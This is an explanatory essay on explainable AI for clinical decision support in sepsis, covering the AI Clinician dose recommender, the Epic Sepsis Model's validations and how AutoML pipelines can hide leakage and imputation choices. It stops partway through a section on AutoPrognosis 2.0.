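# Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support: Safety When Stakes Are High and Time Is Short

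## What is explainable clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. The first systems, in the late 1950s, applied rules that people had written. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to past patients' records and the hospital runs that model on the current patient's. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system as a back end that runs the model on the electronic health record, connected to a screen that shows the clinician an alert or a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation.

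In clinical decision support, an explanation is information about why a system produced a given output or how it behaves in general. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) adds that this information must go beyond the system's performance, so an accuracy figure is not an explanation. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) instead defines explainability by its purpose, as measurable attributes of a system that help clinicians calibrate their trust, which roughly means trusting the system as much as it deserves. Information can meet the first definition but not the second, because it can describe a model correctly without helping a clinician judge when to follow it.

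### One patient, three kinds of system

A hypothetical 58-year-old man weighing 70 kg is in intensive care after bowel surgery. Overnight, his temperature rises, his pulse quickens and his blood pressure gradually falls. He may have sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. He may also be bleeding, short of fluid or in pain.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) suggest a rapid investigation when sepsis is possible and the patient is not in shock, with antimicrobials given within three hours if the concern persists. When sepsis is probable or shock may be present, they recommend giving antimicrobials immediately, ideally within one hour. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these time limits as very low. The limits are treatment targets and do not establish when harm begins.

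*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) divides models for managing fluids and blood pressure in sepsis into three categories: predictive, prescriptive and control-oriented. The same categories apply to the decision support used throughout the man's night.

A predictive system uses a patient's chart to estimate the risk of sepsis and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. Clinicians then have to examine the patient, decide whether infection is likely, send blood cultures, and start or withhold antibiotics. At one academic health system that uses Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning early-warning system, high-risk alerts go first to trained rapid-response nurses, who review the chart, contact the bedside team, and escalate to a physician, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Clinicians also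 have to keep checking patients without alerts, which is easier to forget. Automation bias includes both following an automated suggestion too readily and missing a problem the system did not flag.

Suppose the man does have septic shock. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, about 2.1 litres for him. If his blood pressure stays low, he also needs a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, to bring his mean arterial pressure to about 65 mmHg. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice. After that, the guidance is less specific. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between more fluid and an earlier vasopressor as still uncertain.

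AI Clinician, a research dose recommender from Imperial College London, takes 48 features from the patient's record and recommends broad dose ranges of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour window. The clinician accepts the dose, changes it or rejects it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) uses this system to show how a recommendation could go wrong. Some bodily fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly waterlogged. It also considers only the patient's present state, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that few clinicians would order.

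Judging a dose is harder than judging an alert, I would not say always, but usually.

 

A sepsis alert can eventually be checked against facts such as culture results and the patient's course over the next day. A recommended dose is harder to check because the record holds no outcomes for the doses that nobody gave. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* makes the same distinction in technical terms. A predictive model estimates an outcome from past data, while a recommender learns a policy, a rule that maps each patient state to an action. As of April 2026, no hospital had put a sepsis treatment recommender of this sort into practice, according to Sivaraman and colleagues.

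A closed-loop system measures the man's blood pressure and adjusts the speed of the norepinephrine pump without anyone approving each change. The *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a simple version that Rinehart and coworkers ran on simulated patients. The controller used blood pressure readings to set an infusion rate, with a target of 70 mmHg, plus or minus 5. The simulated patient responded, and the new pressure went back into the controller. The trial in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* used this kind of automatic adjustment in people with sepsis.

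Strictly speaking, this is no longer decision support, because the software acts. The clinician now supervises by choosing the target, checking that the pressure reading is accurate, noticing when the dose climbs for no good reason, and taking over when necessary. If the pressure sensor sits above the level of the man's heart, it will read low, and the pump will deliver norepinephrine that he does not need.

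### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

When a sepsis alert appears, the clinician may want to know what triggered it. Some models are interpretable, meaning that a person can trace the model's own calculation. Many early-warning scores, for example, add up points for each abnormal vital sign, so a nurse can redo the sum by hand and see which sign contributed most. A short decision tree is just as easy to follow.

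A large neural network offers no such route because it combines its inputs through too many intermediate steps for a person to follow. A second program has to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the network has produced its output. This is often a feature attribution, which gives each input, such as blood lactate or pulse, a share of the credit for the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as a normal lactate level that would have kept the risk below the alert threshold.

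An interpretable model's calculation is its explanation. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the calculation, and Amann and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent the model for some inputs. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's calculation.

The boundary between the two families is less clear than their names suggest. Amann and colleagues point out that a regression or a tree stays interpretable only within limits on its complexity and on the number and type of its inputs. Nobody would understand a decision tree with four hundred branches, even if a hospital printed it in full. Gambetti and colleagues list attention weights under intrinsic interpretability. These are numbers inside some neural networks that highlight parts of the input. If intrinsic interpretability requires that a person can follow the calculation, attention weights don't qualify.

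Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as why this man's risk rose at ten past three, while a global explanation covers which inputs the whole model generally depends on and for which patients it performs badly. The points score provides both, because the table of points is the model and the man's own sum shows how it applies to him. For a complex model, the two can give quite different impressions. Each local explanation might look sensible to the doctor, while a global analysis shows that the model depends heavily on whether a nurse has already ordered a lactate test. That would mean the model's output partly reflects a suspicion the staff already had.

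McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) stress in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that both sorts of explanation describe a model's behaviour without giving good reasons for it. An attribution can show that age raised the man's score, but whether age should raise it is a question for the people who chose the data and trained the model. Amann and colleagues also warn that a clinician may mistake a correlation for a cause. If lactate raised the man's predicted risk, lowering his lactate will not necessarily make him safer.

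### Who uses the explanations

A bedside clinician needs to decide whether to act on a particular output for a particular patient right away. McDermid and colleagues match that need with a local explanation, provided at the same time as the prediction. They also see a use for global information about the model, which clinicians could learn during their own training, before any emergency.

Developers use explanations to find out whether the model has learned medically meaningful patterns or accidents of the training data. They can spend weeks rerunning the model and comparing thousands of cases. Unlike a doctor on the night shift, who can only override the model's output, they can retrain the model if an explanation exposes a fault.

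In the English health service, a safety officer stands between these two. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the officer as a senior clinician, professionally registered and trained in risk management, who oversees the search for hazards and the record of how the organisation controls them. The officer also reviews the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes that safety officers use global explanations to look for hazards early and local ones to check the model's reasoning against clinical expectations. Gigiu is the sole author and illustrates the proposal with a simulated sepsis system.

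*IEEE P7001*, a paper on a proposed transparency standard, says that incident investigators need details of the events before and during an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decision process. The paper bases this on the aircraft flight recorder. For our patient, investigators would need the readings as the software received them, including any that somebody later corrected, and the exact version of the model that was running that night. An explanation computed from a record that had since been corrected could describe a decision that the system never made.

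Only the bedside clinician has to use the explanation while the patient is deteriorating. A method that helps a developer find a fault over several weeks may be useless to that clinician, but its failure at the bedside is no reason for developers or investigators to abandon it. Much of the disagreement about explainable AI in medicine seems easier to resolve once it is clear which of these users each side has in mind.

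### The argument from urgency

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), which deals with a deep-learning system for sepsis, notes that many experts cite explainable machine learning as the answer to protecting patient safety. For urgent care, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Errors in these systems can do severe harm.
2. The time in which anyone can catch an error is short, sometimes hours and sometimes minutes.
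3. The clinician cannot see the steps that built the model: how someone, or some other piece of software, cleaned the data, constructed the inputs and chose the model.
4. The clinician is already overloaded, with several patients and many alarms competing for attention.
5. Therefore the clinician needs explanations.

The first four steps could all be true and the fifth still false. Steps 1 and 2 show that the patient needs some safeguard, and step 3 shows why the clinician cannot simply inspect the model. Concluding that the safeguard should be an explanation requires further premises, which supporters of the argument often leave unstated. The explanation must reflect what the model computed. The clinician must also be able to interpret it, and *The Human Body is a Black Box* points out that the focus on explainability assumes, among other things, substantial technical and quantitative expertise.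 Finally, explanations must work better than the alternatives, such as more thorough testing beforehand or a hard limit on the dose.

Steps 2 and 4 also pose a problem for the conclusion, because they explain both why the clinician needs help and why the clinician may not read it. A person with no time to think about a recommendation may have no time to think about an explanation of it. Habli and colleagues describe a closely related dilemma for advisory systems in general, in which clinicians either take the time to form their own opinion, so the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly.

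An explanation gets the clinician out of that dilemma only if checking it takes less effort than working out the case from scratch. Sometimes it does. If the recommender suggests a large dose of vasopressor for our patient, and the attribution shows that nearly all the weight rests on one bizarre blood result, a nurse who remembers that the sample was bad can reject the advice at a glance. With the waterlogged patient, the problem is something that never entered the model, so every input on the list may be correct and the attribution may look perfectly reasonable. Looking at his swollen legs would help, but studying the explanation takes time away from that.

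Checking the patient can also be quicker than checking the model in other settings. Amann and colleagues examine a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest, where each minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival. The system gives no reason for the alert. Under the protocol, the dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and can therefore check the alert directly without knowing how the software produced it.

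Defenders of explanation can fairly reply that not all explaining has to happen during the emergency. A clinician who learned last month that the model cannot register visible swelling can use that knowledge at the bedside without losing time. How short the time is also varies widely. A clinician can read a paragraph of reasons within a four-hour dosing window, but not between the adjustments of a pump that changes its rate every few seconds. So the tension does not refute the argument, but researchers have to measure whether its conclusion holds for real clinicians under real time limits. The following sections test the argument's steps one by one, starting with how severe the failures are and how long anyone has to catch them.

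## How severe are failures, and how little time is there to catch them?

A wrong output harms a patient only if it affects their care. The recommendation to give the fluid-overloaded patient more fluid harms him only if a doctor accepts the dose, a nurse hangs the bag, and the fluid runs in faster than his heart and kidneys can handle. The doctor or nurse can stop it at any of these steps. A missed case of sepsis leads to harm in fewer steps, because no alert appears and nobody acts.

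### Counting the errors that get through

A rough model of this is:

uncaught errors = N × u × (1 − c)

The number of unsafe recommendations that reach patients is N × u × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations, u is the share that are unsafe, and c is the share of unsafe ones that somebody catches in time. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 2% are unsafe. If clinicians catch 60% of the unsafe ones in time, they stop 12 of the 20 and the other 8 reach patients.

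An explanation can change either share. Before deployment, it might help developers find and repair a fault, and halving the unsafe share to 1% would leave 4 uncaught errors instead of 8. At the bedside, it might help clinicians recognize a wrong recommendation, and raising the share they catch to 80% would also leave 4. But a plausible explanation can also lead a doctor to accept bad advice. If the share caught fell to 40%, 12 errors would get through.

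The model counts a slightly high dose and a fatal one as the same error. It also leaves out the safe recommendations that clinicians reject. If they rejected 5% of the 980, 49 patients would lose whatever benefit those recommendations offered. Finally, c is an average over very different kinds of errors. Clinicians probably catch most absurd doses and far fewer plausible ones, so a developer who removes the absurd ones lowers both u and c, and patients benefit less than the formula suggests.

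For an alerting system, N also has to include the times when the software stays silent. Otherwise its missed cases never enter the count.

### The time condition

Catching an error only helps if it happens soon enough:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

The time needed to act includes the wait for the remedy to work. A bedside explanation mainly shortens the time a clinician takes to assess the problem before acting, but lengthens that time if it is hard to understand.

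During surgery, clinicians may have only a few minutes to catch a failure. A patient who has received a muscle-relaxing drug cannot breathe unaided. If the ventilator disconnects, the oxygen in the lungs lasts perhaps a minute or two if the patient was breathing ordinary air, and several minutes if they were breathing pure oxygen. Very low blood pressure also threatens the heart, brain and kidneys within minutes. Low blood glucose usually develops more slowly, over tens of minutes to hours after too much insulin, and can lead to seizures or coma. Rapid-acting insulin keeps working for hours after the injection, so switching off a pump does not immediately stop glucose from falling. These are rough textbook figures, and a frail patient may have less time.

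The harm from sepsis builds up over time, with no comparable deadline. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite earlier studies that associate each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, a 10% risk of death would become 10.4% after one hour and about 11.2% after three. The association does not show that the delay caused the deaths, and it is also unclear when to start measuring the delay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study at three hospitals in which chart reviewers for a national quality measure agreed on this "time zero" in only 36% of cases.

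The time a doctor spends understanding a recommendation matters more when the patient needs treatment sooner. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that intensive care doctors took about 80 seconds per case in a simulated prescribing task. That is a trivial part of a four-hour dosing window, but it could be most of the time available to help a patient whose ventilator has disconnected. In sepsis, I expect noticing that the patient is ill and giving the intravenous antibiotic to take far longer than understanding the recommendation, which limits how much time even a perfect explanation could save.

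The severity of an error also depends on the hospital. A patient may survive an error in a hospital with close monitoring and ventilators but die from the same error in one without them. Nguyen and colleagues describe recent trials in well-equipped hospitals in which patients who received less fluid after the initial treatment died about as often as those who received more, so a moderately wrong fluid dose may not matter much for the average patient there. In an African trial, however, aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and higher mortality.

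### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

The AI Clinician, the research system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis, works on the slower timescale. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. They used data from 17,083 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of admissions between 2001 and 2012. Some of the practice it learned from is therefore old, and Habli and colleagues note that sepsis care has since moved away from fluids and towards vasopressors.

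The 2018 design divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and uses the measurements in each block to assign it to one of 750 patient states. Two patients in the same state get the same advice. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid dose bands with one of five vasopressor dose bands, so the program has 18,750 pairs of state and action to evaluate. For each pair, it estimates Q, the expected total reward from then on. The reward is positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not.

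Q-learning, the method that the developers later used to retrain the system, updates the estimate after each recorded block:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the patient's state, a is the dose the clinicians gave, r is any immediate reward, and s′ is the state in the next block. The "max" uses the action a′ with the highest estimated value in that next state, even if the clinicians did something else. α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Once training ends, the system recommends the action with the highest Q for the patient's current state.

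This can also produce bad recommendations. If only a handful of patients in some state received a certain dose, and they happened to survive, the dose's Q will be too high. Unless the designers exclude rarely tried doses, the system may then recommend that dose to everyone in the state. The reward also arrives only at the end of the stay, so the original training does not directly penalize an hour of very low blood pressure.

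### Four hazards, and what retraining changed

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician's advice against four hazardous scenarios, which cover giving too much or too little of each drug. Expert clinicians helped define the scenarios, and the team included several of the system's developers. The team then counted how often the real clinicians' decisions fit these scenarios across 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III records.

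| Hazardous action | Patient's condition | Decision points with that condition | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (about 54%) |
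| D. Maximum fluid dose | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors use it to judge how full the circulation is, though Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide.

The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous action significantly less often than the clinicians did in A, B and D. In C, which had only 661 cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treats every decision as independent, although many come from the same patient, so the evidence for the significant differences is probably weaker than it looks.

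In scenario A, over half of the patients with very low blood pressure got neither a vasopressor nor much fluid. Festor and colleagues trained separate models to predict when clinicians would take each hazardous action, and used SHAP, a feature-attribution method, to find the inputs that mattered most. In scenario A, these patients tended to be less sick, with lower lactate and lower organ-failure scores, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients near the end of life also remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them. The study calls a decision "unsafe" if it fits a rule about doses and pressures, which does not show that the decision was a mistake or harmed anyone. The study did not compare what happened to the patients afterwards.

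It's a neat use of explanation all the same, although what it explained was the doctors' behaviour and not the AI's.

For retraining, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions. They chose 30 by trial and error, as the smallest penalty that changed the system's behaviour. The penalty is part of r in the update rule above, so withholding treatment from a patient with very low blood pressure now lowers Q directly, even if the patient survives. The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

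Overall, Festor and colleagues report 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians, 20,079 by the original system and 18,929 by the retrained one, or about 22, 20 and 19 per 1,000 decisions. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, and overlap between scenarios A and C can't explain the difference, so one of the figures may be wrong. The ranking is the same with either total. The team tested the retrained system on the same records it had learned from, which could make it look safer than it is.

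These shares happen to be close to the invented 2% in the model. If clinicians caught 60% of the hazardous recommendations, retraining the system would prevent about half an uncaught error per 1,000. Keeping the original system but raising the share clinicians catch from 60% to 70% would prevent about two. On those assumptions, helping clinicians catch more errors looks like a better use of effort than retraining, provided there is a known way to achieve the ten-point increase.

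But a penalty only discourages an action. A rule that blocked the four combinations would remove all of them without needing an explanation or adding work for the doctor, so I think a hard limit is the first thing to try for errors this easy to define. Clinicians would need a way to override the block because, as Festor and colleagues point out, some patients with bleeding around the brain need a blood pressure that would otherwise be too high. Other hazards are harder to put into a rule, and the four scenarios leave out fluid for patients with heart failure.

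Retraining for safety also lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians scored 0. These values are not survival rates. They depend on the reward, and the retrained system's reward included extra penalties, so some drop was inevitable.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The AI Clinician's hazards have been found only in old records, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers tested it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

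Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, externally validated Epic's sepsis prediction model by testing it on patients from outside the developer's own data. Of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's threshold, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

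The model flagged 6,971 stays. About 840 of those patients had sepsis and about 6,130 did not, or roughly seven false alarms for each correct one. Another 1,709 patients had sepsis but got no alert. An alert was most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of these patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

An explanation might have helped a nurse dismiss some of the false alarms. It couldn't have helped the 1,709 patients with no alert, because there was no output to explain. Those patients depended on staff to look for sepsis even without an alert. Many did get treatment that way, so the number of missed alerts doesn't measure how many patients were injured.

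Epic reported better figures, partly because it and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and wasn't clinically meaningful.

A later Michigan study tested whether the same version's predictions came early enough to be useful. The model's accuracy was 87% for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected the model was picking up signs that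 clinicians were already worried. Such an alert can be correct but come too late to be useful, because the doctor has already noticed the problem.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

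The new version of the sepsis prediction model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites.

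False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the model was right, it flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, across the four systems, before clinicians first showed suspicion, such as by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. That's enough time to read an explanation or to examine the patient. But the model is unreliable during the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for that reason.

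Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, but fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test. It did not fall when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. The new version may therefore still depend somewhat on clinicians' suspicion, though much less than the old one did.

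Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were running the new one. Headlines about "the Epic model" are therefore easy to misread. A 2026 meta-analysis, covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found an average AUROC of 0.65, but Epic replied that the studies mostly tested first-generation models.

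Epic also offers a sepsis model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that in a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, the model found 36% of the 189 sepsis cases. Epic objects that the researchers used different criteria for sepsis than the model does, and cites another hospital where children with sepsis received fluids faster after staff began using the model.

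An explanation might have exposed the fault in the adult model before hospitals switched it on. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons the first version performed poorly. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a clinician reading a plain list of inputs might well have objected. But the first version was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum and one of the easier kinds of model to read, and hundreds of hospitals ran it anyway. The Michigan researchers found the failure by comparing the model's scores with what had happened to the patients, without looking inside the model.

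## What does automated model building hide from the clinician?

The third step in the argument from urgency was that the clinician cannot see how the model was built. That is true of most software a hospital buys. With automated machine learning, or AutoML, even the developers may not be able to see this, because a program has made choices that a data scientist would otherwise make and defend. The program takes a table of patient records and an outcome to predict, tries many ways of predicting the outcome from the records, and keeps the one that scores best. The resulting chain of steps is called an AutoML pipeline.

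Automated model building is attractive because it saves labour. *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning* compared an AutoML library with a graduate student on two cardiovascular datasets. The student worked for about 400 hours and the software ran for about 30 minutes per dataset, with similar accuracy. After that much work, though, a student can usually explain to a cardiologist why they removed a particular variable.

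### From patient records to a risk score

Alaa and van der Schaar (2018), in *AutoPrognosis*, describe an AutoML system for clinical risk prediction. It automates five steps:

1. It fills in missing values, which statisticians call imputation. It might use the median of the other patients, or predict the missing value from the patient's other measurements.
2. It constructs or transforms the inputs. In general, a day of pulse readings could become an average, a slope or a count.
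3. It chooses a prediction algorithm and its settings, such as how many decision trees to grow.
4. It calibrates the output, so that of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the outcome.
5. It combines several finished pipelines into a weighted average.

AutoPrognosis has 8 options for the first step, 10 for the second, 20 for the third and 3 for the fourth, including "do nothing" where that is possible. That makes 4,800 pipelines before the software adjusts any settings. It then looks for the best combination:

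(P\*, θ\*) = argmin (1/J) Σⱼ L(P, θ; trainⱼ, validⱼ)

Here P is a pipeline and θ its settings. The software splits the patients into J groups, fits the pipeline to all but one, and measures the loss L, which grows as the predictions get worse, on the group left out. It repeats this until each group has been left out once, and "argmin" selects the pipeline and settings with the lowest average loss. Alaa and van der Schaar instead maximise a measure of accuracy such as the AUROC, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

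Trying every configuration would take far too long, because each needs J rounds of fitting. AutoPrognosis therefore uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which ones to try. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untried configuration, this model gives an expected accuracy and a margin of uncertainty, based on how similar configurations performed. AutoPrognosis adds the two together, tries the configurations with the highest totals, and updates the Gaussian process with the results. For example, if one configuration has an expected AUROC of 0.80, give or take 0.01, and another has 0.78, give or take 0.04, the totals are 0.81 and 0.82. AutoPrognosis tries the second, which looks slightly worse but might turn out much better.

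AutoPrognosis searches 106 dimensions, but Alaa and van der Schaar put the practical limit for an ordinary Gaussian process at about 10. They therefore group algorithms whose results tend to rise and fall together, and learn these groups during the search.

The software then weights each pipeline by the estimated probability that it is the best. If three pipelines with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 estimate a patient's risk at 10%, 20% and 40%, the clinician sees 19%, a figure none of the three produced.

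In tests on ten groups of patients, the full system had the highest AUROC in eight and tied with a Cox model in the other two. A Cox model is a standard regression for the time until an event, and is not much harder to read than a weighted sum. When the search was limited to a single pipeline, it selected one with a Cox model in four of the ten groups. So automating the search does not always produce a complicated model, although averaging several pipelines usually does.

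### What the steps can conceal

Leakage, where an input gives away the outcome, is probably the most damaging thing a pipeline can hide. A sepsis model might use the number of antibiotic doses during the hospital stay, which in old records includes doses given days after the moment of prediction. Those later doses can't be known at the bedside. Cross-validation won't expose the mistake if the left-out patients' records contain the same leak, and the search will then favour whichever pipeline gains the most accuracy from it. A clinician who saw the count in an explanation before release might object to it, as with the antibiotics input in Epic's first model. That is much less likely if step 2 has combined the count with thirty other inputs into one labelled "component 4".

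Other inputs are legitimate but describe the staff as much as the patient. In *DoctorAgents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a team of language-model agents to build prediction models from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database behind the AI Clinician. One of the leading inputs for predicting death in intensive care was how many times staff had measured the patient's blood glucose in 48 hours. For readmission, one was the number of heart-rate readings in the last six hours, and for a long stay, the time since the last lactate test. Wang and colleagues present these inputs as a strength. The inputs do carry information, but some of that information is the staff's own suspicion, as with the lactate orders in Epic's model. If the hospital starts checking everyone's glucose every hour, the scores will change even if the patients' condition stays the same.

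The explanation may not make it obvious that a factor can predict risk without causing it. AutoPrognosis has an "interpreter" that approximates the finished model with if-then rules. One rule from its cardiovascular model classed diabetic patients aged 40 or over who take lipid-lowering drugs as high risk. Alaa and van der Schaar suggest that the drugs are a new risk factor for sorting patients. They may well be useful for that, but presumably because doctors prescribe them to people they already consider at risk. Someone who took the rule to mean that the drugs cause the risk might stop a drug that protects the patient.

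The search can also optimise for the wrong goal. AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. The sigmoid, one of AutoPrognosis's calibration methods, changes the predicted risks but not their order, so it cannot help a search that maximises AUROC for single pipelines. The resulting model could rank patients well and still give a 10% risk to people whose real risk is 25%. An attribution would divide up the 10% without showing that it was wrong. The choice of outcome matters even more. The search takes the outcome label as given, so if the label comes from billing codes, as in Epic's own analysis of its first sepsis model, the search will look for the best predictor of billing codes.

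Finally, the clinician may not see that the top-ranked model barely outperformed the alternatives. Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2022), in *XAutoML*, point out that AutoML tends to produce very different candidates with no significant difference in performance. They imagine a physician, Alice, whose top-ranked model relies heavily on the patient's sex. She disagrees with this and chooses the runner-up after finding that it relies on chest pain during exercise. Her choice may be sensible, but it means that the explanation clinicians will see depends on a choice between two models that perform about equally well, and Alice chose the one whose explanation she already believed.

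### A lactate that nobody measured

In the invented case of the 58-year-old man with possible sepsis, nobody has measured his lactate tonight. Lactate often rises in sepsis and is normally below about 2 mmol/L. The pipeline fills in the missing value with 1.4 mmol/L, the median of the patients in its training data. The model is a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, where −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%.

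| Input | Value the model received | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Average patient | −2.2 |
| Temperature | 38.6 °C | +0.5 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | +0.6 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 62 mmHg | +0.6 |
| Lactate | 1.4 mmol/L | −0.5 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

The model adds 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate above the training average of 2.4, so a value of 1.4 subtracts 0.5. The total of −1.0 corresponds to a risk of 27%. If the hospital has set the alert threshold at 30%, no alert appears. A doctor who opens the explanation anyway will find one reassuring item on the list, "normal lactate". If the patient's lactate is really 4.4, the total should be +0.5 and the risk 62%.

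This explanation is faithful to the model, which received 1.4 and subtracted 0.5 for it. The error occurred one step earlier, so a better attribution method would produce the same reassuring line with more confidence. An interpretable model doesn't solve the problem either, because a points score that gives zero points for a normal lactate would mislead the doctor in the same way.

If the software had filled the gap with the mean, 2.4, instead of the median, lactate would have contributed nothing, the risk would have been 38%, and the alert would have gone off. Whether this man gets an alert therefore depends on a choice the software made for its effect on average accuracy. More elaborate imputation might predict his lactate from his pulse and blood pressure, and would probably give a higher figure. But the explanation would then list high lactate as a separate reason for concern, even though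 it was derived from the pulse and blood pressure already counted. Jarrett, Bica and colleagues (2023) note in *Clairvoyance*, a toolkit for medical data recorded over time, that more sophisticated imputation can make the final predictions worse, depending on the model that follows it.

Another option is to give the model an extra input that records whether anyone measured lactate. In past records, patients without a lactate test probably did better on average, because doctors tend to order the test for patients who worry them. The model may therefore learn to lower its risk estimate when there is no test. The explanation "Lactate not measured: lowers risk" would then be accurate, but it would present the doctor's own lack of suspicion as evidence that the patient is well.

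For this patient, the most useful display might be "lactate not measured", with the risk if lactate were normal and the risk if it were high. Those risks, 27% and 62%, fall on either side of the alert threshold, so the doctor can see that the test could change the decision. A blood gas machine can often give the result within minutes, and running the test is a better use of that time than studying the other contributions.

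### How much automation gains, and where people use it

Imrie, Cebere and colleagues (2022) extended the earlier system in *AutoPrognosis 2.0* and demonstrated it on UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million volunteers. They used 109 variables to predict who would develop diabetes within ten years. Their main measure was the C-index, which is roughly the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people develops diabetes first.

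AutoPrognosis 2.0 scored 0.888, against 0.839 for the best existing risk score, QDiabetes Model C. That looks like a clear win for machine learning, but the other results divide the difference up:

- Refitting a Cox model to UK Biobank with the same variables as QDiabetes raised the C-index from 0.839 to 0.858.
- Giving the Cox model the full set of variables raised it to 0.883.
- Replacing the Cox model with AutoPrognosis raised it to 0.888.

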